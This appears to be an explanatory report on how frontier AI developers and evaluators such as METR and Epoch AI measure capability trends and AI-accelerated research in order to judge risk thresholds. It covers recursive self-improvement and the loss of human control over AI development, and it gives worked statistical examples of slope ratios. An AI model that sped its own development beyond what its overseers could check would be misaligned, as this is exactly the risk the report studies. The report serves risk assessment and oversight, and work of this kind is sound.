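# Capability trends and acceleration measurements as evidence in frontier AI risk judgements

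## Which risk decisions rest on capability trends

A capability trend shows how measured performance changes from one AI model to the next. Developers of frontier models, which are those at or near the highest capability reached at the time, now plot these trends and use them as evidence when they judge how dangerous their own work has become. These developers include Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (GPT) and Google DeepMind (Gemini). With each new frontier model, the developer usually publishes a system card, a document covering the model's capabilities, its behaviour in safety tests and the developer's conclusions about risk.

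Many of those conclusions depend on capability thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a developer's own policy requires stronger safeguards or a new risk assessment. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) calls the underlying promise an if-then commitment. If a model has a certain capability, the developer must have certain protections in place, and will delay deployment or development if necessary. By December 2024, Anthropic (Responsible Scaling Policy), OpenAI (Preparedness Framework) and Google DeepMind (Frontier Safety Framework) had all published fairly detailed policies of this kind.

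Most thresholds concern harm that someone could do with a model, such as building a biological weapon. Capability trends matter mainly for a different threshold, which concerns how a model affects its developer's own research.

### The feedback loop

AI research takes a great deal of skilled labour. People adjust settings, run thousands of experiments, compare outputs and look for ways to get more performance from the same hardware. If a model can take over a good share of that work, the next model arrives sooner. That model is more capable and takes over a larger share, so the one after it arrives sooner still. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement. 80,000 Hours points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each cycle also leaves people less time to check that a model is safe before it helps to build its successor.

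The industry has had this worry since at least 2023. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes OpenAI's framework from that year on a "concentrated burst of capability gains" that could outstrip the company's ability to react. No one yet knows how large such a burst would be. AI researchers in interviews cited by Transformer put the possible increase in pace anywhere between a factor of two and a factor of 20, and Tom Davidson of the research non-profit Forethought has suggested that capabilities might increase a thousandfold in a year.

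Besides the concern about speed, people may lose track of how research proceeds if AI systems do most of it. OpenAI has warned in a post that people could lose practical control over AI development this way, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. OpenAI also wrote in the post that fully autonomous self-improvement "is not happening today". A partial version is happening, in which human researchers use AI models as assistants and work faster.

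The partial version may not grow into the full one. A tool that makes research a constant 30% faster raises the pace only once, while the feared loop requires each improvement to raise the pace further. The two cases look alike at first because the trend line steepens in both.

### Why pace needs a series of models

Some thresholds are about a skill. In September 2026 OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. OpenAI meant that Astra, if suitably equipped, can find unknown security holes and work out how to use them to attack a wide range of well-defended systems, without a human directing it at every stage. Testing for this skill is laborious, but evaluators need to test only Astra. Karnofsky recommends tying such thresholds to "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could in principle run. For a weapons threshold, that might mean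 having the model guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon.

The pace of progress can't be measured from a single model. A capability index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks into one number. If a new model scores 160 and an earlier model scored 145 a year before, progress over that year was 15 points. To claim that progress has doubled, one also needs an earlier period in which it ran at about 7.5 points a year. Comparing the two rates takes at least three models, and a trustworthy comparison takes many more because every score has some error. Attributing the change to AI also requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe directly.

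It also follows that a pace threshold applies to a company's research programme more than to any one product. This distinction reconciles two Anthropic documents from November 2026. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that the model had not met the company's threshold for automated research. The next day, in a filing to the US securities regulator, Anthropic declared the threshold met, citing its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models.

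### What the policies count as too fast

Anthropic has redrawn this threshold several times. In March 2025 it split the threshold into one level for a model that could fully automate entry-level AI research and another for a model that could dramatically accelerate the rate of "effective scaling" (Anthropic 2026, policy history). In version 3.0, of February 2026, it instead described the threshold as compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Some readers took that to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity, so Anthropic clarified in version 3.1, in April, that it meant a doubling in the rate at which AI capabilities as a whole improve. Version 3.3 took effect on 26 May. When Zinner looked at the policy page in November, its latest dated entry was a risk report from August.

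As Zinner sets out the policy, Anthropic can reach the threshold by either of two routes. One is substitution: a model able to do the work of the company's whole staff of research scientists and engineers, at a price that competes with theirs. That is a skill, if an enormous one, and evaluators could in principle look for it in a single model. The other route is dramatic acceleration, and it has several parts:

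- The factor is two. Anthropic must observe or expect as much progress in one year as the baseline would give in two.
- The baseline is twofold. Anthropic compares the pace with what it would expect if AI made no significant contribution to research, and also with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such a contribution.
- The cause matters. It must be plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
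- The trend must seem likely, if it continues, to bring even greater acceleration.

The last condition separates a loop from a one-off boost. The distinction between productivity and progress also matters. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's research in 2026. Staff using the company's most capable internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, while METR put the rise in the pace of model improvement at about 1.9 times. Such self-reports may well be inflated, but even a true twelvefold gain in each researcher's output need not produce a twelvefold gain in progress, because research is also limited by computing power and the time experiments take.

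OpenAI's threshold is harder to trigger. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* quotes the Critical threshold for self-improvement from version 2 of the Preparedness Framework, which also has two branches. The "leading indicator" is a superhuman research-scientist agent. The "lagging indicator" is a model that causes a generational improvement in a fifth of the time equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. For example, a generational improvement that took ten months in 2024 would have to take two. A company whose pace of progress had doubled would meet Anthropic's threshold but fall well short of OpenAI's.

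The same critique faults OpenAI for leaving the key terms undefined. The framework doesn't define a generational improvement, explain how to decide when two improvements are equivalent, or specify a number of months. The critique proposes instead a halt once a model's time horizon passes two months, as measured by an independent body. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes half the time. This threshold would be checkable, but it would measure skill instead of pace, so a company could accelerate a long way before reaching it.

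The definition matters because OpenAI's two levels have different consequences. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI may not deploy a model at the lower level, High, until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. This wording may change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a rewrite was under way.

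The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework likewise had a level for models whose use substantially accelerates AI progress over past rates. A shared industry standard is still only a proposal. Around the end of November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed requiring companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set capability limit, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). They would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning.

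### How the task tests ran out

Until recently, developers could mostly do without trends. They could test the model on automatically scored research tasks, each much easier than a researcher's whole job. If the model fails these tasks, it surely cannot do the job, and it is unlikely to be transforming the pace of research either. Results used this way are rule-out evidence, because a low score shows that the model has not reached the threshold.

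The argument works only when a model fails the easy tasks. A model that passes them might be able to do the whole job, or it might still be very bad at choosing a worthwhile question or noticing that a result is wrong. Karnofsky anticipated this problem in 2024, when he wrote that most evaluations used tasks much easier than those needed to cause a catastrophe. He thought these evaluations could reassure people then but might not be enough as capabilities improved.

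In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating entry-level research. It added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. The same month, METR reviewed Anthropic's broader argument that the model posed very little catastrophic risk through automated research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim, though the risk could still have been low.

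*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, reports that the best of the task tests had saturated by August, meaning that the strongest models scored too high for the tests to distinguish between them. Ruling out a capability requires a low score, which a saturated test no longer gives for these models. Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with noticeably less confidence.

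Anthropic had to rely more on other evidence. The autonomy chapter of its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, presents the task tests alongside a staff survey, excerpts in which the model fell short of human researchers, external testing and a plot of the capability trajectory. The trajectory has one clear advantage over a fixed set of tasks, which has a ceiling. An index can keep rising as long as someone adds harder benchmarks.

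### Describing, ruling out and forecasting

Developers and their reviewers put these trends to three uses, which demand different things of the evidence.

Describing the present pace is the least demanding use of a capability trend. METR's central figure does this. Since October 2025, the index scores of Anthropic's models have grown at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). "About twice as fast" is a fair summary, and the interval shows how uncertain the estimate is.

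Showing that a threshold has not been crossed is much harder, because the whole plausible range has to lie below it, not just the best estimate. METR's range includes a factor of two, so its measurement supports "about twice as fast" but can neither establish nor exclude a doubling. METR also compared Anthropic's recent progress with the company's earlier trend, whereas the policy's baseline is progress made without significant help from AI. METR's ratio is therefore too low for the policy's purpose if AI was already helping before October 2025, and too high if Anthropic once had an unusually fast stretch without such help.

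Anthropic has used both the cause and the size of the acceleration to argue that the threshold has not been crossed. In April it acknowledged that Mythos Preview's gains were above the previous trend, but attributed them to factors other than AI-accelerated research. It concluded that the threshold remained uncrossed, though with less confidence than for any earlier model. In August it relied on size, and Zinner quotes its estimate of an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated that figures in the private version of the report implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards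 "not yet". Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thought that METR's later findings and Anthropic's policy, taken together, meant the threshold had already been crossed. Because the estimate is so close to two, the judgement depends on whether the burden is to prove that the threshold has been crossed or that it has not.

Anthropic based its November declaration on forecasting, which estimates when a developer will reach a threshold. The words "observe or expect" in the policy permit this, with good reason, since a benchmark trend shows acceleration only after the research behind it is finished. In its filings, Anthropic had warned investors on 26 October that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards, and it added on 2 November that this had happened before. In its November filings, the company went within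 eight days from stating that it "may imminently meet" a threshold to stating that it had met it.

Outsiders can hardly check a forecast. Anthropic did not name the future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them or when. METR saw some of the company's forecasts but could not publish them. It reports in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, arguing that the details might give others a roadmap for going faster. He may be right, but the public is left with a forecast made by the company that is subject to the threshold.

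Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. Zinner lists what the company plans to have in place at that point, including records of all critical AI-development activity, which AI systems would search for security threats and worrying behaviour by people or other AI systems. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also announced in a post on 30 November that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones, and that it had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*. In the same post he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days.

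## How benchmark scores become a capability measure

Anthropic compares two slopes on a capability index to judge whether its models are improving faster than before. The result depends on how far apart the index places each pair of models. Each benchmark separates models only over a short stretch, so an index covering several years has to combine many benchmarks. For example, every early model scores zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and every recent model scores close to full marks on WinoGrande, a common-sense test from 2019.

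### Putting models and benchmarks on one scale

Exam designers had this problem long before AI developers did, because they often need to compare candidates who sat different papers. Their usual solution is item response theory (IRT), a statistical model that estimates the ability of test takers and the difficulty of test items on one scale. In its two-parameter form, the chance of a correct answer is

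P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the person's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination, meaning how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. With a discrimination of 1, a person one unit above the question has a 73% chance, two units above 88% and three units above 95%. The same distances below give 27%, 12% and 5%. With a discrimination of 2, one unit above is already enough for 88%.

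In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) apply almost the same formula to AI. They treat a whole benchmark as one question and use a model's average score in place of the chance of success, because developers often publish only the average. Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which corresponds to discrimination.

Suppose an old model has scores on an easy and a medium benchmark, and a new model has scores on the medium one and a hard one:

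| Benchmark | Slope | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 73% | no score |
| Medium | 1 | 27% | 73% |
| Hard | 2 | no score | 12% |

If we set the difficulty of Easy at 0, the old model's 73% there puts its capability one unit higher, at 1. Its 27% on Medium puts it one unit below that benchmark, so Medium has a difficulty of 2. The new model's 73% on Medium then gives it a capability of 3. The new model scores 12% on Hard, which would put it two units below that benchmark if the slope were 1. Because the slope is 2, the distance is only one unit, so Hard has a difficulty of 4. The new model's capability is therefore two units higher than the old model's, even though it scored 12% on Hard and the old model scored 73% on Easy.

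Using the same numbers to fill the empty cells gives predicted scores of about 95% for the new model on Easy and about 0.2% for the old model on Hard. Anyone can check these predictions by running the tests.

The estimated gap between the two models depends on Medium, the only benchmark both were tested on. Without it, the remaining scores would be consistent with any gap. In real data, a model from 2023 and one from 2026 may share no benchmark but be linked through models in between that were tested on overlapping sets of benchmarks. The estimated gap also depends on the slope of the linking benchmark. If Medium had a slope of 2 instead of 1, the same scores would put the models one unit apart instead of two. The example takes the slopes as known because scores from two models aren't enough to estimate them.

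A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by searching for the values that bring predicted scores closest to real ones. Ho and colleagues had 179 models and 38 benchmarks, with scores for 1,324 of the 6,802 possible pairs. They left out any model with scores on three benchmarks or fewer, because it would add little to the comparison of the others. They also suspect that the estimates overstate the difficulty of their newest benchmarks. Few models do well on a new benchmark, so most of its scores lie along the flat bottom of the curve, where a large difference in difficulty hardly changes the score.

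### Why the scale needs anchors

Even a perfect fit does not determine the scale's zero or unit, so someone has to choose them, as Celsius did with the freezing and boiling points of water. Adding 5 to every capability and difficulty leaves the gaps between them unchanged, so the predicted scores stay the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predicted scores unchanged.

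The paper uses WinoGrande for both, setting its difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The research organisation Epoch AI, where several of the paper's authors work, publishes a continuously updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The ECI instead uses two models as anchors, setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that these two models therefore have no uncertainty, and that the interval around any other model describes its position relative to them. In Epoch AI's *ECI frontier trend*, GPT-4 scores about 126 and Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, scores about 162.

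The choice of anchors doesn't affect a slope ratio, which is the slope of a trend after some date divided by the slope before it. Changing the unit multiplies both slopes by the same number, and moving the zero changes neither. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistical consultant who has worked with METR and Epoch AI, Anthropic's first published plot gave the value of 130 to the wrong model, a later release also called Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic corrected this in its next system card. The mistake changed the numbers on the axis but gives no reason to doubt the slope ratios.

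### Anthropic's version of the index

That plot showed the Anthropic ECI, or AECI, which the company introduced in the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It uses Epoch AI's method with different data, covering about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public dataset, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Anthropic counts each configuration separately, so a model run with and without step-by-step reasoning has two scores.

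Anthropic fits the internal and external scores together, but few models and few tests appear in both. In the example above, this would be like having hundreds of benchmarks on each side and only a handful like Medium between them. An error in those few would move Anthropic's models up or down relative to everyone else's, so the company warns against comparing AECI scores directly with public ECI scores. Comparisons between successive Claude models are probably less affected, provided that those models were given many of the same internal tests.

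The mix of benchmarks is a greater worry, and Anthropic calls it the largest uncertainty in the measure. Another reasonable selection could have given more or less weight to Mythos Preview's strengths. This is hard to avoid because the method counts each benchmark as one entry, however many questions it contains. MMLU, a general-knowledge test with about 16,000 questions, is a single number in the paper's data. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding any information. A company that maintained twenty coding tests and two vision tests would therefore mostly be measuring coding ability. Anthropic used the benchmarks it regularly tracks, and acknowledges that this is also a selection.

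### How METR turns human time into a scale

METR measures a task's difficulty in units of the time it takes a person, rather than estimating it from the models' results alone. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on two existing sets of tasks and 66 new, shorter ones, then gave the tasks to AI models.

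A later version of the suite has 228 tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR uses them. About four people typically attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so that one hour and four hours average to two. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable timings and used an expert's estimate instead. Each model then attempts the tasks repeatedly, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure, regardless of how long the model takes.

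METR next fits a curve for each model:

log-odds of success = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the human time in minutes, and α and β are estimated from the model's results. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so they equal zero at 50%. This happens when log₂(t) equals α/β. If α is 4 and β is 0.5, then log₂(t) is 8 and the 50% time horizon is 2⁸ = 256 minutes, a little over four hours. On the same curve, the model has an 80% chance of success at tasks that take a human about 37 minutes. A four-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can do four-hour tasks reliably.

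This is the IRT formula again, with the logarithm of human time in place of difficulty and the logarithm of the horizon in place of ability. The result is much easier to interpret than an ECI score. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes human time as a common currency that lets METR compare very different tasks.

METR plots the horizon on a logarithmic axis because it has grown exponentially. Kwa and colleagues found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. On a linear axis, the early models would all sit near the bottom of the plot and the later ones would rise steeply. On a logarithmic axis, every doubling takes up the same height, so a constant doubling time gives a straight line, and an upward bend means that the doubling time has shortened. The logarithmic axis also suits the fitted curve, which assumes that a model's log-odds of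 success fall by the same amount each time a task doubles in length. Under that assumption, equal steps on the axis are equal steps in difficulty.

That second reason is only roughly true. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed the results of 26 AI models without assuming it, instead estimating from the data how difficulty rises with the time a task takes a person. Over most of the range, difficulty rose about as METR assumes, but it hardly rose between tasks that take a person 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for the models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's plot.

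### Does capability have a natural unit?

Nguyen and Fithian could find the uneven stretch because they had a second scale to compare with the first. Critics of capability trends question the basis for treating that second scale, or any other, as evenly spaced. Tests can show that one model is better than another, but it is harder to measure how much better, and a claim about acceleration depends entirely on the size of those differences.

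The table shows a hypothetical company that releases one model a year, each 10 index points above the last. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon when the ECI launched, so the horizon in this example quadruples each year. The last column shows the same models on a stretched index that counts every point above 140 twice.

| Year | Index | Horizon in minutes | Stretched index |
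|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 4 | 120 |
| 1 | 130 | 16 | 130 |
| 2 | 140 | 64 | 140 |
| 3 | 150 | 256 | 160 |
| 4 | 160 | 1,024 | 180 |
| Slope ratio, last two years to first two | 1 | 16 | 2 |

All three columns put the models in the same order. Progress has not accelerated on the index. Its pace has doubled, the factor in Anthropic's threshold, on the stretched index and has risen sixteenfold in plain minutes. Such a change of scale is called monotone because it preserves order while altering the distances. Someone could defend the stretched index, even if it looks contrived, by arguing that the step from a good student to a working researcher is greater than any earlier step.

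The spacing of ECI scores comes largely from the shape of the curve that relates capability to benchmark scores. The IRT formula assumes the same shape for every benchmark. With a slope of 1, it makes the step from 50% to 73% about as large as the step from 88% to 95%. Ho and colleagues also tried a curve that rises in a straight line and stops at 0% and 100%, which makes the first step more than three times as large as the second. The two versions fitted the data almost equally well, with R² values of 0.864 and 0.868 (1 would be a perfect fit). They also did similarly well in cross-validation, which tests a fit on scores held back from it, so we can't tell from the scores which spacing is right.

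The choice matters most when a model is close to the top of nearly every benchmark. It matters less when some of the model's scores are mid-range, because the usual curve is nearly straight there too. Mythos Preview stood above most of the benchmarks in the AECI, so its score, the most important one for Anthropic's argument, was also the most sensitive to this assumption.

The set of benchmarks also changes over time. People write new ones to suit current models, since a test that every model passes or fails is of little use. Epoch AI's collection favours widely used benchmarks that are not yet saturated. Many of the older ones in the paper, such as HellaSwag and TriviaQA, test common sense and factual knowledge. Those from 2024 and 2025 include FrontierMath, SWE-Bench Verified and Terminal Bench, which test advanced mathematics, software repair and work at a computer's command line. Over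 the same period, developers began releasing reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering and are particularly good at such tasks.

The index may therefore have shifted towards the new models' strengths just as those models arrived, making progress look faster. The newer benchmarks may also separate models more sharply than the older ones. The fitted slopes are supposed to account for this, but the example with Medium shows how much a wrong slope can change a gap. METR's suite also combines sets of short and long tasks, and its trend could bend in the same way if the longer tasks separate models more sharply. Two indices that both turned upwards in 2024 would then show the same artefact, so their agreement would not be independent evidence of acceleration.

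### How far the replies go

Defenders of these measures can answer that the ECI gets its units from benchmark scores and the time horizon gets its units from human working time. If only one of them were distorted, plotting one against the other should give a curve.

Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of METR's horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both, and tested it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, and each additional unit of capability corresponded to a horizon about 40 times longer. The science benchmark GPQA Diamond alone gave an R² of 0.75, and the median for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. For the AECI, *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI* reports an R² above 0.99, based on values read off Anthropic's plot.

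These correlations are good evidence that the measures track much the same thing, but weaker evidence about bends, because any two quantities that rise steadily for years will correlate strongly. In the table above, the index and the stretched index correlate with an R² of 0.97, although progress doubles on only one of them. A value of 0.85 is therefore easily compatible with a bend in only one of the measures. The value for the AECI is much less compatible with such a bend, but it comes from a small number of models. Neither value would reveal a distortion that both measures share.

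A second reply is that the index predicts scores. The average R² between the paper's predicted and actual results was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. One number per model would not predict scores this well if it were a meaningless average. The prediction errors also follow a pattern. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-Bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests whether a model can tell where a picture was taken, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite. A single number leaves out this specialisation, and an index weighted towards coding would favour Claude.

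Accurate predictions support the idea of a common scale, but they can't show that the scale is evenly spaced. In the example with two models, if we replace each capability and difficulty x with e^x, the old model moves from 1 to 2.7, the new one from 3 to 20.1 and Medium from 2 to 7.4. With a slope of 1, the formula for the score becomes capability divided by the sum of capability and difficulty. The new model's predicted score on Medium is then 20.1 / (20.1 + 7.4), or 73%, as before. Every other prediction also stays the same once the slopes are included, but steady progress on the original scale becomes exponential on the new one.

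Robustness checks ease some of the worries about benchmark selection. Ho and colleagues refitted the index 100 times with random benchmarks left out, and the yearly gain stayed between 0.43 and 0.64 units in 95% of the fits, against 0.55 in the main analysis. Leaving out benchmarks at random can't correct a bias that most of them share, however. Ho and colleagues also compared benchmarks for which AI developers publish their results with benchmarks for which they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the first group, about a fifth of a year's progress, and the difference was not statistically significant. Developers were apparently not inflating the index much by training for the tests they advertise.

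The shape of METR's trend doesn't depend much on human time being an even measure of difficulty, so the flat stretch in METR's scale matters less than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each model's ability directly, without converting it into human time. After a linear rescaling, these abilities almost coincided with METR's published horizons on a logarithmic axis (R² = 0.996). The shape still depends on METR's tasks and on the logistic curve, which both calculations use.

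Epoch AI's claim is narrower than the one the critics reject. It calls the ECI linear because a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but says that other things people care about need not be linear in ECI points. On that reading, a slope ratio describes the index, and it can show a change in pace as long as the index stays consistent. Using the ratio in a risk judgement also requires assuming that equal gains on the index matter equally for research, which no benchmark score establishes.

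The best check for a shared artefact would be a measure built from different data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares four measures and finds strong evidence of a speed-up in three: the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon and a purpose-built mathematics index. These three are less independent than they look, because they rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, and because the mathematics index draws on FrontierMath and two other benchmarks that were also in the data for the original ECI paper.

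The fourth measure comes from WeirdML V2, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code for a machine-learning problem, without outside tools. It showed no speed-up. One would expect this if the speed-up in the other measures came from the choice of benchmarks, but also if developers had truly accelerated progress only on the kinds of task they train for. Epoch AI had just one year of WeirdML results from before the reasoning models, which may be too little to reveal a speed-up.

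## How to test whether a trend has accelerated

To calculate a slope ratio, an analyst fits one line to the earlier scores in a series and another to the later ones. The analyst first has to decide which models to include, what date to give each one, what kind of curve to fit and where the breakpoint (the date or model at which the slope may change) can fall. The analyst also needs a test of whether the bent line is really better than a straight one. These decisions can change the result from a doubling of the pace to an increase of a third.

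### Which models count

Most analysts use only record-setters, which are models that scored higher than every earlier release. Developers also publish many small, cheap models that reveal little about the limits of what AI can do. In Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which covers December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of 149 models set a record.

Some models set a record only because their score came out too high by chance. GPT-5 Pro counts as a record-setter in Epoch AI's data from September 2026, although it beat GPT-5 by only 0.3 points and its 90% interval is 3.6 points wide. Refitting the index can also change which models count as record-setters. GPT-5.2 was two points below Gemini 3 Pro in the 2025 data but slightly above it in the 2026 data. An analyst can avoid selecting models by luck if they count every main numbered release, such as GPT-4 and GPT-5, whether or not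 it set a record, but they then have to decide which releases are the main ones.

Another option is to use the best score available on each day, but the result then depends on how often developers release models. Suppose a developer's capability rises by a steady 12 points a year. If it releases one model a year, its best public score is on average six months, or 6 points, behind its actual capability. If it switches to a release every two months, the average gap shrinks to 1 point. The switch adds an extra 5 points to the public score even though research has not sped up.

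The analyst must also choose whether to measure the trend across the whole field or for one developer. OpenAI set ten of the 13 records that reasoning models set in Epoch AI's data between September 2024 and June 2026, while Google DeepMind set two and Anthropic one. The field's trend is therefore weak evidence of Anthropic's own pace, which is what matters for the company's threshold. A trend fitted only to Claude models measures that pace but has fewer data points.

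### Which date each model gets

Analysts usually date a model by its public release, which can be ambiguous. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) dates GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct to 15 March 2022, when the original GPT-3.5 came out, while Epoch AI's copy of METR's results gives 18 September 2023. The model is one of the earliest points on the trend if it is dated to 2022, but the 2023 date puts it six months after GPT-4, which had a much longer time horizon, so it sets no record and drops out of the series.

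The date a developer finished a model would often be better than the release date for judging the pace of research. If a company holds a finished model back for four months and releases the next one immediately, the release dates show a slow stretch followed by a fast one, even if the research went at a constant pace. However, outsiders rarely know when a developer finished a model.

### A slope ratio on six invented models

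Suppose a developer releases a model every six months, with these scores:

| Model | Years since A | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 120 |
| B | 0.5 | 123 |
| C | 1 | 126 |
| D | 1.5 | 134 |
| E | 2 | 140 |
| F | 2.5 | 146 |

This example uses C as the breakpoint and includes it in both lines. Ordinary least squares fits each line by minimizing the total of the squared distances between the scores and the line. The slope is 6 points a year from A to C and 13.2 from C to F. The slope ratio is 13.2 / 6 = 2.2, so the pace has more than doubled.

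If the breakpoint is moved from C to D, the line from A to D rises by 9 points a year and the line from D to F by 12, a ratio of only 1.3. The ratio changes because the 8-point step from C to D now falls in the earlier period instead of the later one.

A third analyst might fit separate lines to A–C and D–F, with no model in common.

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope | Later slope | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
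| C, included in both lines | 6 | 13.2 | 2.2 |
| D, included in both lines | 9 | 12 | 1.3 |
| Between C and D, separate lines | 6 | 12 | 2.0 |

The separate lines fit these scores perfectly, but they imply a different history, in which the pace doubled and scores also made a one-off jump of 5 points, since the first line would have reached only 129 by the time D scored 134.

An analyst who doesn't allow for the jump when fitting the trend may mistake it for a change of pace. If E and F had scored 137 and 140, progress would have been 6 points a year both before and after the jump, but breaking the trend at C would still give a ratio of 1.5. Anthropic's policy treats a one-off boost very differently from a lasting acceleration, so it matters whether the method can distinguish them.

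### What kind of curve to fit

Progress might curve upwards gradually rather than follow straight lines. There would then be no breakpoint, and the slope ratio would depend on which two periods the analyst compares. Progress might also be about to level off.

Ge and colleagues argue that the time-horizon data support levelling off about as well as they support exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of METR's 15 record-setting models. Its inflection point, where growth begins to slow, fell on 6 June 2025. The curve's mean squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

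That comparison favours the S-curve because of how it measures error, which is unrelated to the curve's shape. METR fits its trend to the logarithm of the horizon, so an error by a factor of two counts the same for a model with a one-minute horizon as for one with a two-hour horizon. Ge and colleagues minimised the error in minutes and used the same measure to compare the two fits, so a few 2025 models with horizons above an hour dominate the result. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the two fits aren't directly comparable.

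The curve also implies a ceiling, which can be checked against later models. An S-curve of this kind is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection point. METR had measured a horizon of about 91 minutes for a model from April 2025 and 110 minutes for one from July, so the ceiling would be a little over three hours. Claude Opus 4.5 came out five days after the last model in the data, with an estimated horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks. This is some evidence against the predicted ceiling, though the estimate's uncertainty interval was too wide to refute the curve alone.

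Ge and colleagues' better argument is the idea behind the curve, that each technique may follow its own S-curve, rising quickly and then levelling off. If a new technique arrives whenever an old one levels off, and their effects multiply, overall progress can look exponential for years. In their model, ordinary training had its inflection point in November 2024, and step-by-step reasoning then kept overall capability rising. If so, the steady past trend depended on a supply of new techniques, and a curve fitted to old scores cannot show that the supply will continue.

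### Where the breakpoint may fall

An analyst can fix the breakpoint in advance, for example at the first reasoning model, or let a computer search for it. In its study of the data up to December 2025, Epoch AI tried 5,000 dates as breakpoints. For each date it fitted two lines that met there, and it kept the date with the smallest total squared error. It left out the first and last tenths of the period because one of the lines would have had hardly any models to fit.

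The best-fitting date for the change in trend was 8 April 2024. The top ECI score rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year afterwards, a ratio of 1.85. To estimate the uncertainty, Epoch AI randomly resampled the data and repeated the fit. The 90% intervals were 1.3 to 3.1 for the ratio and March 2023 to August 2024 for the date. This is good evidence of some acceleration but weak evidence about its size and date.

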